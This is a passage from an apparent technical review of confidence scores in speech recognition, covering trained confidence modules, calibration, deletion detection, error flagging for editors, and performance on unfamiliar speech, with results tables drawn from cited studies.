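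*Confidence Estimation for Black Box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Kastanos, Ragni and Gales, 2019) added features to a similar network one group at a time, also on Georgian telephone speech. Random confidence scores would give an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.631.

| Features | NCE | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| The words themselves | 0.04 | 0.750 |
| + durations | 0.05 | 0.767 |
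| + posteriors | 0.28 | 0.903 |
| + posteriors adjusted by a decision tree | 0.29 | 0.912 |
| + competing words, letters and lattice scores | 0.30 | 0.923 |

Training helps more where the posterior is poor. The recognizer in *Maximum Entropy Confidence Estimation for Speech Recognition* (White, Droppo and colleagues, 2007) pruned so heavily that its lattices often held a single path, so only other features could distinguish the words. The posterior is also poor for individual lattice links. When Li, Ness and colleagues scored every link in their lattices, the raw posteriors ranked them slightly worse than chance, with an area of 0.225 against 0.247 for chance, while the trained network reached 0.754. The posteriors probably did poorly because a single link often holds only part of its word's probability.

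### Testing a word against "anything else"

Most of these features compare a word with rivals that the recognizer considered. If the speaker uses a word outside the recognizer's vocabulary, all the rivals are wrong too. Utterance verification avoids this limit by comparing the word with a separate model that stands for everything else. Lleida and Rose (1996), in *Likelihood Ratio Decoding and Confidence Measures for Continuous Speech Recognition*, set it out as a statistical test, in which the system accepts a word if

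P(Y|λc) / P(Y|λa) > τ

Here Y is the stretch of sound, λc is the model of the recognized word, λa is the alternative model and τ is a threshold. If both probabilities were exact, no other test could catch more false words while rejecting the same share of correct ones. In practice both are estimates, and it is unclear what data should represent "anything else".

Lleida and Rose combined two alternative models. A background model, trained on all the speech, cancels disturbances that affect all sounds alike, such as a noisy line, because they lower both the top and the bottom of the ratio. An "imposter" model for each speech sound is trained on cases in which the recognizer wrongly reported that sound. In tests on telephone queries about films, training the models to raise the ratio for correct words and lower it for incorrect ones improved performance at the best threshold by more than 40%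 on sentences that the system's grammar allowed, and by more than 15% on other sentences.

Verification works much better on some kinds of mistakes than on others. Rahim, Lee and Juang (1997), in *Discriminative Utterance Verification for Connected Digits Recognition*, studied spoken telephone and credit card numbers. They used a general "filler" model trained on speech without digits, and an "anti-digit" model for each digit trained on all the other digits. Using only the digit's own score, without an alternative model, raised the average equal error rate by about 6.5 percentage points.

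The system rejected more than 99% of utterances that were not numbers. Finding misrecognized digits in spoken numbers was much harder. Without rejection, 91.0% of the numbers were entirely right. Rejecting the least certain 5% raised this to 93.7% of those left. For 1,000 numbers, that means rejecting about 30 of the 90 wrong ones and 20 right ones. Further training of the digit and filler models raised the figure to 96.1%, partly because it also made the recognizer more accurate.

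A misheard digit sounds much like the digit the recognizer reported, so a broad alternative model does little to help detect the error. *A new approach to utterance verification based on neighborhood information* describes an alternative model built from the models closest to the recognized one. In a Bell Labs dialogue system, this model lowered the equal error rate for telling correctly recognized words from misrecognized ones by more than 20% compared with standard anti-models.

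### Recalibrating a closed recognizer

Many companies buy speech recognition as a service and cannot see inside it. Kastanos and colleagues point out that these services typically return only the best word sequence, with little or no information about the alternatives. If a service does return a confidence score, its customers can still improve that score. *Calibration of Confidence Measures In Speech Recognition* (Yu, Li and Deng, 2011) treats this as a separate step after recognition, which needs only the customer's own recordings with correct transcripts.

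They developed three calibrators. The first is a maximum entropy model, which is related to logistic regression when the labels are right or wrong. Its "distribution constraints" let the effect of a score follow a curve instead of a straight line. The other two are an ordinary neural network and a deep belief network, which has more layers and learns part of its structure from unlabeled data before training on labels.

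Besides the original score, a calibrator can use knowledge of the application, such as which words users say and how often. Suppose the vendor's score is 0.7 for both "call" and "oh" in a voice-dialing system. Most users begin with "call", so at that score it may be right 95% of the time, while "oh" may be right only half the time because it is often a misheard breath. A calibrator that uses only the score has to give both words the same confidence, but one that also uses the word itself can rank "call" above "oh", which improves the ranking as well as the calibration.

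Word identity can improve confidence models considerably. In *Predicting speech recognition confidence using deep learning*, Huang, Kumar and colleagues added features based on word identity, and on combined information from several words, to a classifier that scores whole utterances. The classifier's rate of rejecting correct results fell by 38.6%. Word identity helped far less in the Georgian experiments, which had only 25 hours of speech for training and testing the confidence models.

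### The confidence estimation module

Recognizers that write text token by token created a new need for trained confidence models. These recognizers have no compact lattice, so posteriors over all the alternatives take too much computation. The obvious substitute is the probability the recognizer assigns to each token, often called the softmax probability after the function that produces it.

*Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) found that some of an attention-based recognizer's most confident transcripts were badly wrong. The study compared this recognizer with a conventional one, both with a word error rate of 7% to 8% on audiobooks, and kept only the utterances above a confidence threshold. As the threshold rose, the conventional recognizer's error rate fell steadily, but the attention-based recognizer's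 error rate rose sharply near the top of the scale.

Part of the trouble comes from training methods that make the recognizer more accurate. One is label smoothing, which trains the recognizer to give the right token a probability of about 0.8 instead of 1 and to spread the rest over the other tokens. Removing it raised the NCE of the token probabilities from −0.20 to 0.11 on clean recordings. But it also raised the word error rate from 7.5% to 10.6%, and on harder recordings NCE fell from 0.13 to −0.13.

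Li, Qiu and colleagues therefore left the recognizer unchanged and added a confidence estimation module, a small network that scores each token after the recognizer has chosen it. Its inputs are a summary of the audio the recognizer attended to, the internal state from which it predicted the token, and a numerical representation of the token. These pass through one layer of 256 units, and the output is a number between 0 and 1. The module adds 0.4% to the recognizer's 184 million parameters.

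For the labels, the recognizer produces its eight best transcripts of each training utterance, and a program aligns each with the reference. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy

L = −(1/T) × Σ [cₜ log pₜ + (1 − cₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

where T is the number of tokens, cₜ is a token's label and pₜ its confidence. This is the average of the cross-entropy that NCE uses, so a lower loss means a higher NCE on the same data. A recognizer makes few mistakes on speech it was trained on, which leaves few wrong tokens to learn from. Li, Qiu and colleagues blanked out more of the audio during this stage to provoke additional errors.

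The module ranked words better, raising the precision-recall area from 0.981 to 0.990 on clean recordings and from 0.927 to 0.962 on harder ones. NCE rose from −0.18 to 0.19 on the clean recordings but fell from 0.14 to 0.04 on the harder ones. Although the module was trained to output probabilities, its scores still needed recalibrating. After its scores and the original ones were both corrected with a curve fitted on separate recordings, the module had the higher NCE on the clean recordings (0.35 against 0.27) and on the harder ones (0.27 against 0.20).

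Not every recognizer needs such a module. *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* (2021) compared popular methods on four speech collections and found that a simple method was a strong baseline. This method rescales the recognizer's token scores with one learned temperature, measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible tokens, and adds up the results for each word.

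### From word pieces to words

Tokens in these recognizers are often pieces of words, and a word can often be split in several valid ways. *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "morning", which can be "mor" + "ning" or "morn" + "ing". If the recognizer uses one split and the reference uses the other, the alignment marks both pieces as errors even though the word is correct, and the confidence module learns from false labels.

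A wrong word can also consist entirely of matching pieces. If the recognizer writes "cat" for "cats", and the reference splits "cats" into "cat" + "s", the only piece in the output matches. Wang, Soltau and colleagues (2021), in *Word-level confidence estimation for RNN transducers*, give every piece the label of its whole word. This also supplies more examples of errors, which are scarce when the recognizer is accurate.

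Qiu and colleagues likewise align whole words, but their module gives one score per word, at its last piece. The module uses attention, which learns how much weight to give each input, to draw on the earlier pieces and the audio. Another version can also use the recognizer's eight best transcripts. They tested these designs on about 14,000 voice searches.

| Confidence score | NCE | ROC area | Precision-recall area (wrong words) |
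|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizer's own probabilities | 0.24 | 0.873 | 0.28 |
| Module trained on pieces | 0.27 | 0.885 | 0.33 |
| Module trained on words | 0.37 | 0.928 | 0.47 |
| The same, with eight transcripts | 0.43 | 0.941 | 0.51 |

Training on words helped far more than training on pieces, which helped only a little. A version that could read all of the chosen transcript but none of the others had an NCE of only 0.36, so the gain from the eight transcripts came mainly from comparing alternatives. The module had learned to use agreement among transcripts, as the N-best features of the 1990s did. Here, unlike in the Georgian experiments, training improved the ranking substantially, probably because the recognizer's own probabilities were a weaker starting point than lattice posteriors.

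### A module that sees only the search

All these modules read the recognizer's internal state, so each needs adapting to a new recognizer design. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) uses only numbers from the beam search, which extends several partial transcripts at once and keeps those with the highest total scores.

Trained confidence models start from a conflict between a token's own probability and its place in the best transcript. Suppose that after "the patient takes", the recognizer gives "fifty" a probability of 0.55 and "fifteen" 0.45. The rest of the sentence has a probability of 0.6 after "fifty" and 0.9 after "fifteen". Multiplying these gives 0.33 for the transcript with "fifty" and about 0.41 for the one with "fifteen", so the search outputs "fifteen", although it ranked second at its own step. A token ranked second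 can't have a probability above 0.5, and one ranked third can't exceed one third, because each token ranked above it is at least as probable. When such tokens are correct, their probabilities understate their reliability.

The word-level module has only five inputs. One is the word's rank, which is the worst rank among its tokens. With one layer of 64 units, the module has about 450 parameters. The token-level version has about 640 because it also receives the four highest scores at each step.

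Jia and Van hamme emphasize the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between average confidence and accuracy in any bin. The table shows word-level results on clean audiobooks for three recognizer designs. "Attention + CTC" combines a text-generating decoder with a frame-by-frame network. A transducer also predicts from the preceding tokens.

| Recognizer and score | Maximum calibration error | Expected calibration error | NCE | ROC area |
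|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention + CTC, own probabilities | 17.91% | 1.67% | 0.336 | 0.931 |
| Attention + CTC, module | 8.17% | 0.35% | 0.356 | 0.899 |
| CTC alone, own probabilities | 18.95% | 2.08% | 0.326 | 0.929 |
| CTC alone, module | 7.36% | 0.37% | 0.431 | 0.930 |
| Transducer, own probabilities | 25.56% | 2.57% | 0.179 | 0.908 |
| Transducer, module | 11.95% | 0.71% | 0.142 | 0.768 |

The module more than halved the maximum calibration error with every design, but with two of the three it made the scores worse at ranking right words above wrong ones. For the transducer, the chance that a wrong word scores above a right one rose from about 9% to 23%. An editor looking for errors would do better with the transducer's original probabilities, while the module suits a program that accepts words above a fixed threshold.

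The missing top-four scores probably explain much of the loss in ranking. At the token level, the module with those scores slightly improved the first recognizer's ROC area, from 0.919 to 0.923, and without them the area fell to 0.898. Removing rank had the least effect on the maximum calibration error at the word level, raising it only from 8.17% to 8.93%, although the argument about the search suggests that rank should matter most. Removing the number of tokens raised the error to 17.21%. A word's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens the word has.

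Jia and Van hamme did not test a correction curve on the original probabilities, like the one Li, Qiu and colleagues used, which might have improved calibration without changing the ranking. They left out temperature scaling because a single temperature cannot correct scores that are too high in some ranges and too low in others, but a curve with several segments can.

The tests also included larger modules that read the recognizer's internal state. One was a version of Qiu and colleagues' word-level design, reduced to about 100,000 parameters. On the transducer, it kept the ROC area at 0.908 and raised NCE to 0.337, compared with 0.142 for the small module, but its maximum calibration error stayed at 25.58%. The small module is also limited to the winning transcript. If "fifty" and "fifteen" lead to complete transcripts with nearly equal total scores, none of its five inputs measures how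 close they were.

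## How many recognition errors do confidence scores find?

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, measured how many recognition errors confidence scores flag for an editor, and how many of the flagged words are really wrong. They ran 90 three-minute English recordings through each of eight commercial services and Whisper, an open recognizer from OpenAI. Aligning the output with reference transcripts gave 394,348 word pairs.

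A word is flagged as doubtful if its confidence score falls below a threshold. For each transcript, Kuhn and colleagues used the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of flagged words that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that are flagged.

| Recognizer | Word error rate | Average threshold | Precision | Recall | ROC area |
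|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Amazon | 8% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

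About half of the flagged words were correct, and the flags missed about half of the errors. These figures are optimistic because they use the best threshold for each transcript, which someone correcting a new transcript wouldn't know. The best threshold differed widely between recognizers, and for Whisper it also varied between transcripts, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so an editing program with one fixed threshold would do worse.

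### Why a respectable ROC area gives this result

Whisper's confidence scores have an ROC area of 0.83, so they rank correct words above wrong ones far better than chance. In a transcript of 1,000 words with 80 errors, a recall of 0.54 means the system flags 43 wrong words and misses 37. At a precision of 0.48, it also flags 47 correct words, for about 90 flags in all. These counts are approximate because the word error rate also counts missing words and the precision and recall are averages over transcripts.

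The 47 false flags fall on 920 right words, so the false-alarm rate is only 5%. On an ROC curve, a recall of 54% at that rate looks good. But the transcript has more than eleven right words for every wrong one, so 5% of the right words outnumber 54% of the wrong ones. The general formula is

precision = eR / (eR + (1 − e)F)

where e is the share of words that are wrong, R is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate. With R and F fixed at Whisper's values, precision is 91% if half the words are wrong, 48% if 8% are wrong and 18% if 2% are wrong. A more accurate recognizer therefore needs better confidence scores just to keep the same precision.

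At the same recall, nine out of ten flags would be right if the system raised only about 5 false flags instead of 47. The editor would notice the difference at once, but the ROC area would rise by less than 0.03 if the rest of the curve stayed the same.

Trained scorers also lose much of their recall when the flags have to be more reliable. *Ask, Don't Guess* compares six scorers on meetings and dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. It counts only the errors that the recognizer avoids on a recording of the same speech from a close microphone. In one collection of meetings, 21.5% of the tokens are wrong in this sense. A score based on the entropy of the recognizer's own probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread, finds 24% of these tokens at 50% precision and 4% at 70% precision. The best trained scorer finds 62% at 50% precision and 33% at 70%. Across the paper's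 four collections, the highest recall at 70% precision ranges from 11% to 49%.

### Highlighting doubtful words for editors

Kuhn and colleagues also tested whether flags of this quality help people. They asked 36 native German speakers to each correct three Whisper transcripts with word error rates of about 6%. The participants made corrections while the recording played and could not replay it. One version of the editing program had no highlights, one underlined about 4% of the words, and one underlined 13% to 21%.

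On average, the participants reduced the word error rate by 47% without highlights, 48% with sparse highlights and 45% with dense ones. These differences could easily be due to chance, although a study of this size could have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

With sparse highlights, the odds that a participant changed an error were 2.6 times as high if it was highlighted. Since the total did not improve, either the highlights drew attention away from other errors, or they marked obvious mistakes that people would have corrected anyway. With dense highlights, the link between highlighting and correction was not significant. Of the 16 participants who commented on the feature, 10 found it irritating and 7 ignored it after a while. Kuhn and colleagues expect no benefit for editors who can stop and replay the recording either, but they did not test this.

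### From token scores to word scores

An editor needs word scores rather than token scores. *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* compares three ways of combining the log probabilities of a word's tokens: their sum, minimum and mean. Using the sum is equivalent to multiplying the token probabilities.

Suppose a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.4, 0.99 and 0.99. The sum corresponds to a probability of 0.39 and the minimum to 0.40, but the mean corresponds to 0.73. The mean therefore ranks this word above a one-token word with a probability of 0.7, although its first token is much more doubtful. Later tokens are often easy to predict once the first is fixed, so they raise the mean even when the first token is doubtful. The mean also discards the number of tokens, although words with more tokens are wrong more often. The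 sum accounts for this number because every additional token lowers it.

The table gives the ROC areas for one recognizer trained on audiobooks. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve for the sum, with wrong words as the target. Common Voice is a collection of short texts read aloud by volunteers.

| Recordings | Word error rate | Sum | Minimum | Mean | Precision-recall area |
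|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | 2.7% | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.809 | 0.22 |
| Audiobooks, harder | 6.0% | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.805 | 0.30 |
| TED talks | 13.3% | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.803 | 0.40 |
| Common Voice | 28.6% | 0.648 | 0.627 | 0.609 | 0.49 |

Across all collections and measures, the sum and the minimum were significantly better than the mean and did not differ significantly from each other. *Pisets* (Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) found the same order with Whisper on Russian lectures.

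Down the table, the ROC area falls while the precision-recall area rises, so the two measures give different answers about where the scores work best. The precision-recall area rises largely because errors become more common. Random scores would reach about 0.03 on the clean audiobooks and 0.29 on Common Voice, so relative to chance, the 0.22 on the audiobooks is a much larger improvement than the 0.49 on Common Voice. *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* warns that results from different collections are not comparable, because the recognizer's accuracy differs between them, and so does the set of right and wrong words. The last two collections also differ from the speech used in training.

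Results from different recognizers are also hard to compare, even on the same recordings. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* also averages token probabilities, but its ROC area on the same clean audiobooks is 0.93, compared with 0.81 for the mean in the table. Its recognizer had a higher word error rate (4.6%), and some of the additional errors may have been easy to detect.

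More elaborate processing of the same probabilities helps a little. On the TED talks, the best method used summed entropies with a learned temperature, averaged over 64 runs that each switched off random parts of the network. It raised the ROC area to 0.86 and the precision-recall area from 0.40 to 0.44.

### Words the recognizer left out

No confidence threshold can flag a word that the recognizer skipped, and Kuhn and colleagues excluded 7,489 such deletions from their figures. Given the average word error rate of 11% across the nine recognizers, deletions make up roughly one error in six. If they counted as undetected errors, average recall would drop from about 0.52 to about 0.43.

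Some current services still leave out many words when the speaker whispers. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, streamed dictated messages to eleven recognizers in October and November 2026. Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had word error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% on messages read in a quiet room, and 34.7% and 8.8% on whispered messages. Missing words accounted for almost all of the gap between the two services on whispered messages. Zoom Scribe and two AssemblyAI models left out 26% to 28% of the whispered words, while seven other recognizers left out at most 3%. The main test had only one speaker, but the same three services also lost many whispered words in a collection with 107 speakers.

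Transcripts with higher confidence can have more missing words. In *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ragni, Li and colleagues (2018) selected telephone transcripts by their average confidence. Raising the minimum average to about 0.8 reduced every type of error, but raising it further selected transcripts with more and more missing words. This may be because leaving out a difficult word removes a low score from the average.

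A missing word can still leave traces, such as a pause between two recognized words or an unusual word sequence. Ragni and colleagues trained a network on such features to estimate two probabilities for each recognized word: that it is correct, and that a word is missing after it. On telephone speech in Swahili, Tagalog and Georgian, the area under the ROC curve was 0.83 to 0.85 for correctness but only 0.73 to 0.74 for missing words. They attribute the weaker result to having few examples of missing words in the training data and a limited set of features. Their network also cannot distinguish one missing word from several in a row.

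Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence...*, estimate how many words are missing in each gap. They use Poisson regression, a standard method for predicting counts. Together with the expected numbers of substitutions and insertions, this gives an estimate of the word error rate without a reference transcript:

estimated word error rate = (D + I + S) / (L + D − I)

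Here D, I and S are the expected numbers of deletions, insertions and substitutions, and L is the number of words in the output. The denominator is an estimate of how many words the speaker said.

In one example, the recognizer dropped the street name "upsal" from an address and transcribed the next word, "at", as "absolut". A model trained only on word correctness gave "absolut" a confidence of 0.62. A model also trained to predict missing words and whether the whole utterance was right gave it 0.24. Across about 14,000 voice searches, however, adding only the missing-word prediction hardly improved the word scores. The area under the precision-recall curve for wrong words rose from 0.451 to 0.459. Adding only the whole-utterance prediction raised it to 0.489.

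Later systems look for dropped words with a separate detector or by examining the skipped audio. The deletion detector in *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) finds 45% of its targets on average, with a false-positive rate of 4.7%, and 63% in a test condition designed around missing words. The scorer in *Ask, Don't Guess* examines the audio that the recognizer passed over before writing the next token, which is where a dropped word would be.

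### Uses with cheap false alarms

A recall of 50% is too low for an editor who has to find every error, but it can be useful when flags are quick to check. Bondarenko and colleagues tested Whisper's own scores on seven Russian lecture recordings of 20 to 40 minutes. Flagging about 5% of the words found 35% of the errors, again without counting missing words. Flagging words at random would have found about 5%. A journalist who would otherwise publish the transcript unchecked could find many errors this way with little work.

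The scores also work fairly well for deciding which transcripts need an editor. In the tests by Kuhn and colleagues, the rank correlation between a transcript's average confidence and its word error rate was between −0.42 and −0.88, depending on the recognizer. An average over several hundred words is much less affected by a few misleading scores.

People who cannot look at a screen have to check a transcript by ear. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) had 48 participants read phrases aloud and then listen to a synthetic voice read back the recognizer's output. In one condition, the voice slowed from 200 to 140 words per minute whenever confidence in the whole phrase was below 0.93. In a pilot test, this threshold had flagged 85% of the phrases with errors and 25% of the correct ones.

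| Playback | Correct judgments | Time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| All phrases slowed | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Only low-confidence phrases slowed | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Beep before low-confidence phrases | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Slowing only the doubtful phrases was significantly better than slowing all of them, but its advantage over normal speed could be due to chance. A false alarm delays the listener by only about a second, so the threshold can be set to flag more phrases. Because listeners know what they said, they also catch errors that word scores cannot flag. Across all conditions, they located 62% of the missing words and 49% of the substituted ones, but only 2% of the inserted ones.

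A program can also use the scores to choose between transcripts. Qiu and colleagues had their model choose among the recognizer's top four candidates for each voice search, which lowered the word error rate from 6.4% to 6.1%. An error in one word's score matters little if the better transcript still scores higher.

Interrupting a speaker is more disruptive, so *Ask, Don't Guess* weighs the expected number of corrected errors against the number of interruptions and repeated words. Its system asks what the speaker said between two recognized words, and a language model then revises only that part of the transcript. In simulated meetings with fewer than six interruptions a minute, this removed 16% of the word errors with replies from close-microphone recordings and 23% with replies in synthetic speech. A language model that corrected the transcript from the five best candidates, without asking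 anyone, removed 6%.

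## What happens on speech unlike the training data?

On unfamiliar speech, a recognizer makes more errors, and its confidence scores may also become worse at flagging them. Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose a score flags 54% of the wrong words and 5% of the right ones, roughly as Whisper's did in tests by Kuhn and colleagues. In a 1,000-word transcript with 30 errors, it misses 14 of them. If harder speech raises the number of errors to 280, it misses 129 at the same detection rate, and more if that rate falls.

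Researchers call recordings out-of-domain data when they differ in kind from those used to train the recognizer or its confidence model. The difference may be in the speakers, the wording, the microphone or the noise.

### From audiobooks to telephone calls

Li and colleagues trained a recognizer on 57,700 hours of audiobooks without transcripts and 100 hours with them. They trained their confidence module, a small network that takes the recognizer's internal state as input, on the same 100 transcribed hours. A second model of similar design gave each utterance a single score. The table shows equal error rates, where lower is better, on audiobooks, TED talks and telephone conversations.

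| Recordings | Word error rate | Words: raw probabilities | Words: trained module | Utterances with an error | Utterances: raw probabilities | Utterances: trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | 2.7% | 21.6% | 16.4% | 31.4% | 42.0% | 21.5% |
| Audiobooks, harder | 4.9% | 19.9% | 15.4% | 45.2% | 38.6% | 18.4% |
| TED talks | 9.4% | 24.1% | 18.3% | 72.1% | 47.7% | 23.2% |
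| Telephone calls | 28.3% | 20.2% | 18.6% | 82.7% | 36.6% | 28.4% |

The word error rate is ten times as high on the calls as on the clean audiobooks, yet the raw probabilities separate right words from wrong ones about equally well on both. The module trained on audiobooks keeps its advantage over the raw probabilities on prepared talks but loses most of it on casual calls. Its equal error rate is 24% lower than theirs on clean audiobooks and on talks, but only 8% lower on calls.

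The utterance scores follow the same pattern. The trained model halves the equal error rate on audiobooks and talks and lowers it by 23% on calls. On talks, the raw probabilities are barely better than random scores, which would give an equal error rate of 50%. One wrong or missing word makes an utterance wrong, but it probably has little effect on a score that combines many confident words.

The calibration results did not match the ranking results. On the talks, the module had a lower NCE than the raw probabilities, 0.122 against 0.168. Li and colleagues had already passed both sets of scores through a correction curve fitted on separate recordings, so a simple error of scale cannot explain the difference. On the calls, which resemble audiobooks even less, the module had the higher NCE, 0.338 against 0.264. Many more words are wrong on the calls, which makes the initial uncertainty per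 word roughly twice as high. The same number of near-certain mistakes therefore lowers NCE less there, which may be why the module came out ahead.

### Repairs with and without new transcripts

Li and colleagues then looked for fixes that don't change the recognizer or require human transcripts of the new speech. These fixes need only recordings of that speech and separate text from the same domain.

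Their first repair uses the recognizer's own transcripts of the new recordings as the reference. During training, a program blanks out parts of the same recordings, the recognizer transcribes them again, and the module learns to treat every difference from the first transcript as an error. One in ten training examples comes from the new speech and the rest from audiobooks. If the recognizer transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" both times, the module wrongly learns to treat "fifty" as correct. Li and colleagues warn that the first transcripts may be too poor to help on very different speech.

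The second repair gives the module the predictions of an additional language model, trained on text from the new domain. This is meant to keep the module from assigning low confidence to phrases that are common on the telephone but rare in books. A word is more likely to be correct if either language model gives it a high probability.

On the talks, adding the machine-made transcripts alone lowered the module's equal error rate for words from 18.3% to 16.4%. Adding the extra language model alone did not help (18.6%), and using both brought the rate to 16.1%. For whole utterances, the language model alone lowered the rate from 23.2% to 22.0%, and using both lowered it to 19.2%. Using both also raised NCE for words from 0.122 to 0.347 on the talks and from 0.338 to 0.469 on the calls. The equal error rate for words on the calls fell from 18.6% to 14.8%, so the module could still learn from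 transcripts with more than a quarter of the words wrong.

A better recognizer does not guarantee better confidence scores. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added untranscribed recordings from the new domains to the recognizer's own training. Its word error rate on the calls fell from 28.3% to 24.2%, but the module's equal error rate rose from 18.6% to 19.0%. With both repairs, the equal error rate was 16.8%, still higher than the 14.8% for the less accurate recognizer. The additional training may have removed mainly the errors that were easiest to detect.

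Human transcripts of the new speech can bring a larger improvement. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* tests a recognizer and several confidence modules, all trained on audiobooks, on Common Voice, the collection of short texts read by volunteers. The recognizer had a word error rate of 45.8%. Every word-level score had a negative NCE, from −0.485 for the raw probabilities to −0.198 for the small module that uses only search scores. The raw probabilities still ranked the words best, with an ROC area of 0.792 against 0.778 for the small module. Training that module on 20,000 transcribed utterances from Common Voice, with the recognizer unchanged, raised its NCE to 0.412 and its ROC area to 0.891. The search scores already contained the information needed to find the errors, but the module trained on audiobooks had learned a relation between scores and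 errors that did not fit the new speech.

### Fine-tuning Whisper to score words

A confidence model trained on many kinds of speech might need less repair. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, started from Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of recordings from the web. They copied the network and replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number between 0 and 1. The copy receives a recording and the finished transcript, and the number it outputs at the last token of each word is that word's confidence.

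They trained a small version, with 39 million parameters, and a large one on 1,700 hours of English from Common Voice. For comparison, they used the same recordings to train a 96-million-parameter module that follows the word-level design of Qiu and colleagues. The large Whisper model produced all the transcripts. The table gives ROC areas, and the rows below the first cover eight unfamiliar collections.

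| Recordings | Raw probabilities | Older module | Small Whisper | Large Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
| Audiobooks, clean | 0.783 | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.922 |
| Audiobooks, harder | 0.809 | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.920 |
| VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches) | 0.736 | 0.706 | 0.733 | 0.773 |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.865 | 0.898 |
| FLEURS (read sentences) | 0.764 | 0.735 | 0.785 | 0.828 |
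| French audiobooks | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.810 | 0.896 |
| Italian audiobooks | 0.728 | 0.705 | 0.682 | 0.851 |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 0.794 | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.863 |
| Average of the eight unfamiliar sets | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.869 |

Aggarwal and colleagues write that the older module consistently beat the raw probabilities, but its ROC area was smaller on five of the eight unfamiliar collections, although the difference on French was slight. On the parliamentary speeches, it still had the larger precision-recall area for detecting wrong words, 0.28 against 0.22, so it put more errors among the words it rated most doubtful but ranked the remaining words less well. An editor with time to check only a few words would still have gained from it.

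Aggarwal and colleagues credit Whisper's pretraining for the better results on unfamiliar speech. The small version's results support this. It beats the older module on seven of the eight unfamiliar sets with fewer than half as many parameters, so size cannot be the reason. But the two also differ in design, since the small version processes the sound with its own network and the module reads features from the recognizer. Aggarwal and colleagues did not train the same small network from random starting values, which would have separated the effect of pretraining from that of design.

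Going from the small to the large version also raises the average, from 0.80 to 0.87, which is slightly more than the gain from the older module to the small version. The gain from size is largest in Italian, where the small version ranks words worse than the raw probabilities do. So pretraining alone was not enough to make the confidence scores reliable in every language.

The large version may lead partly because it scored transcripts from the same model it started as, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, because it also led in a test on a commercial recognizer. On the harder audiobooks, without further training, it reached an ROC area of 0.938, compared with 0.862 for the service's own confidence scores and 0.821 for the small version. Its disadvantage is the extra computation, since a large second network has to process every recording.

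### Recalibrating scores in noise

Noise changes the sound without changing the words, so it allows a more controlled test. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) mixed 400 sentences with artificial noise that had the spectrum and rhythm of speech but no words. They used 29 noise levels, with signal-to-noise ratios from +10 decibels (speech with ten times the power of the noise) to −18 decibels (noise with about 63 times the power of the speech). A medium-sized Whisper model transcribed the noisy recordings.

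Recognition errors rose rapidly once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 0 decibels, the level at which speech and noise are equally strong. Calibration did not break down until somewhere between −5 and −10 decibels. From −18 to −5 decibels, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but had a probability above 0.7.

Huo and colleagues tried to correct the confidence of only these overconfident tokens. A small classifier estimates which tokens are wrong despite a high probability, using features such as the token itself, the five highest scores and a summary of the sound. A second network sets a temperature above 1 for each flagged token, which lowers its confidence. The other tokens keep their original scores.

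In the noisiest range, this reduced the expected calibration error from 8.6% to 3.6% and tripled NCE from 0.064 to 0.192. But the equal error rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. At the equal-error threshold, the system would catch 72 of every 100 wrong tokens instead of 71, with about one fewer false alarm per 100 correct tokens.

The share of tokens that were wrong but scored above 0.7 fell from 11.1% to 6.6%. But the ranking hardly changed, so raising the threshold for accepting tokens above 0.7 on the original scores would have had much the same effect. Only about 30% of the tokens the classifier flags are overconfident errors, so it also lowers the scores of many other tokens.

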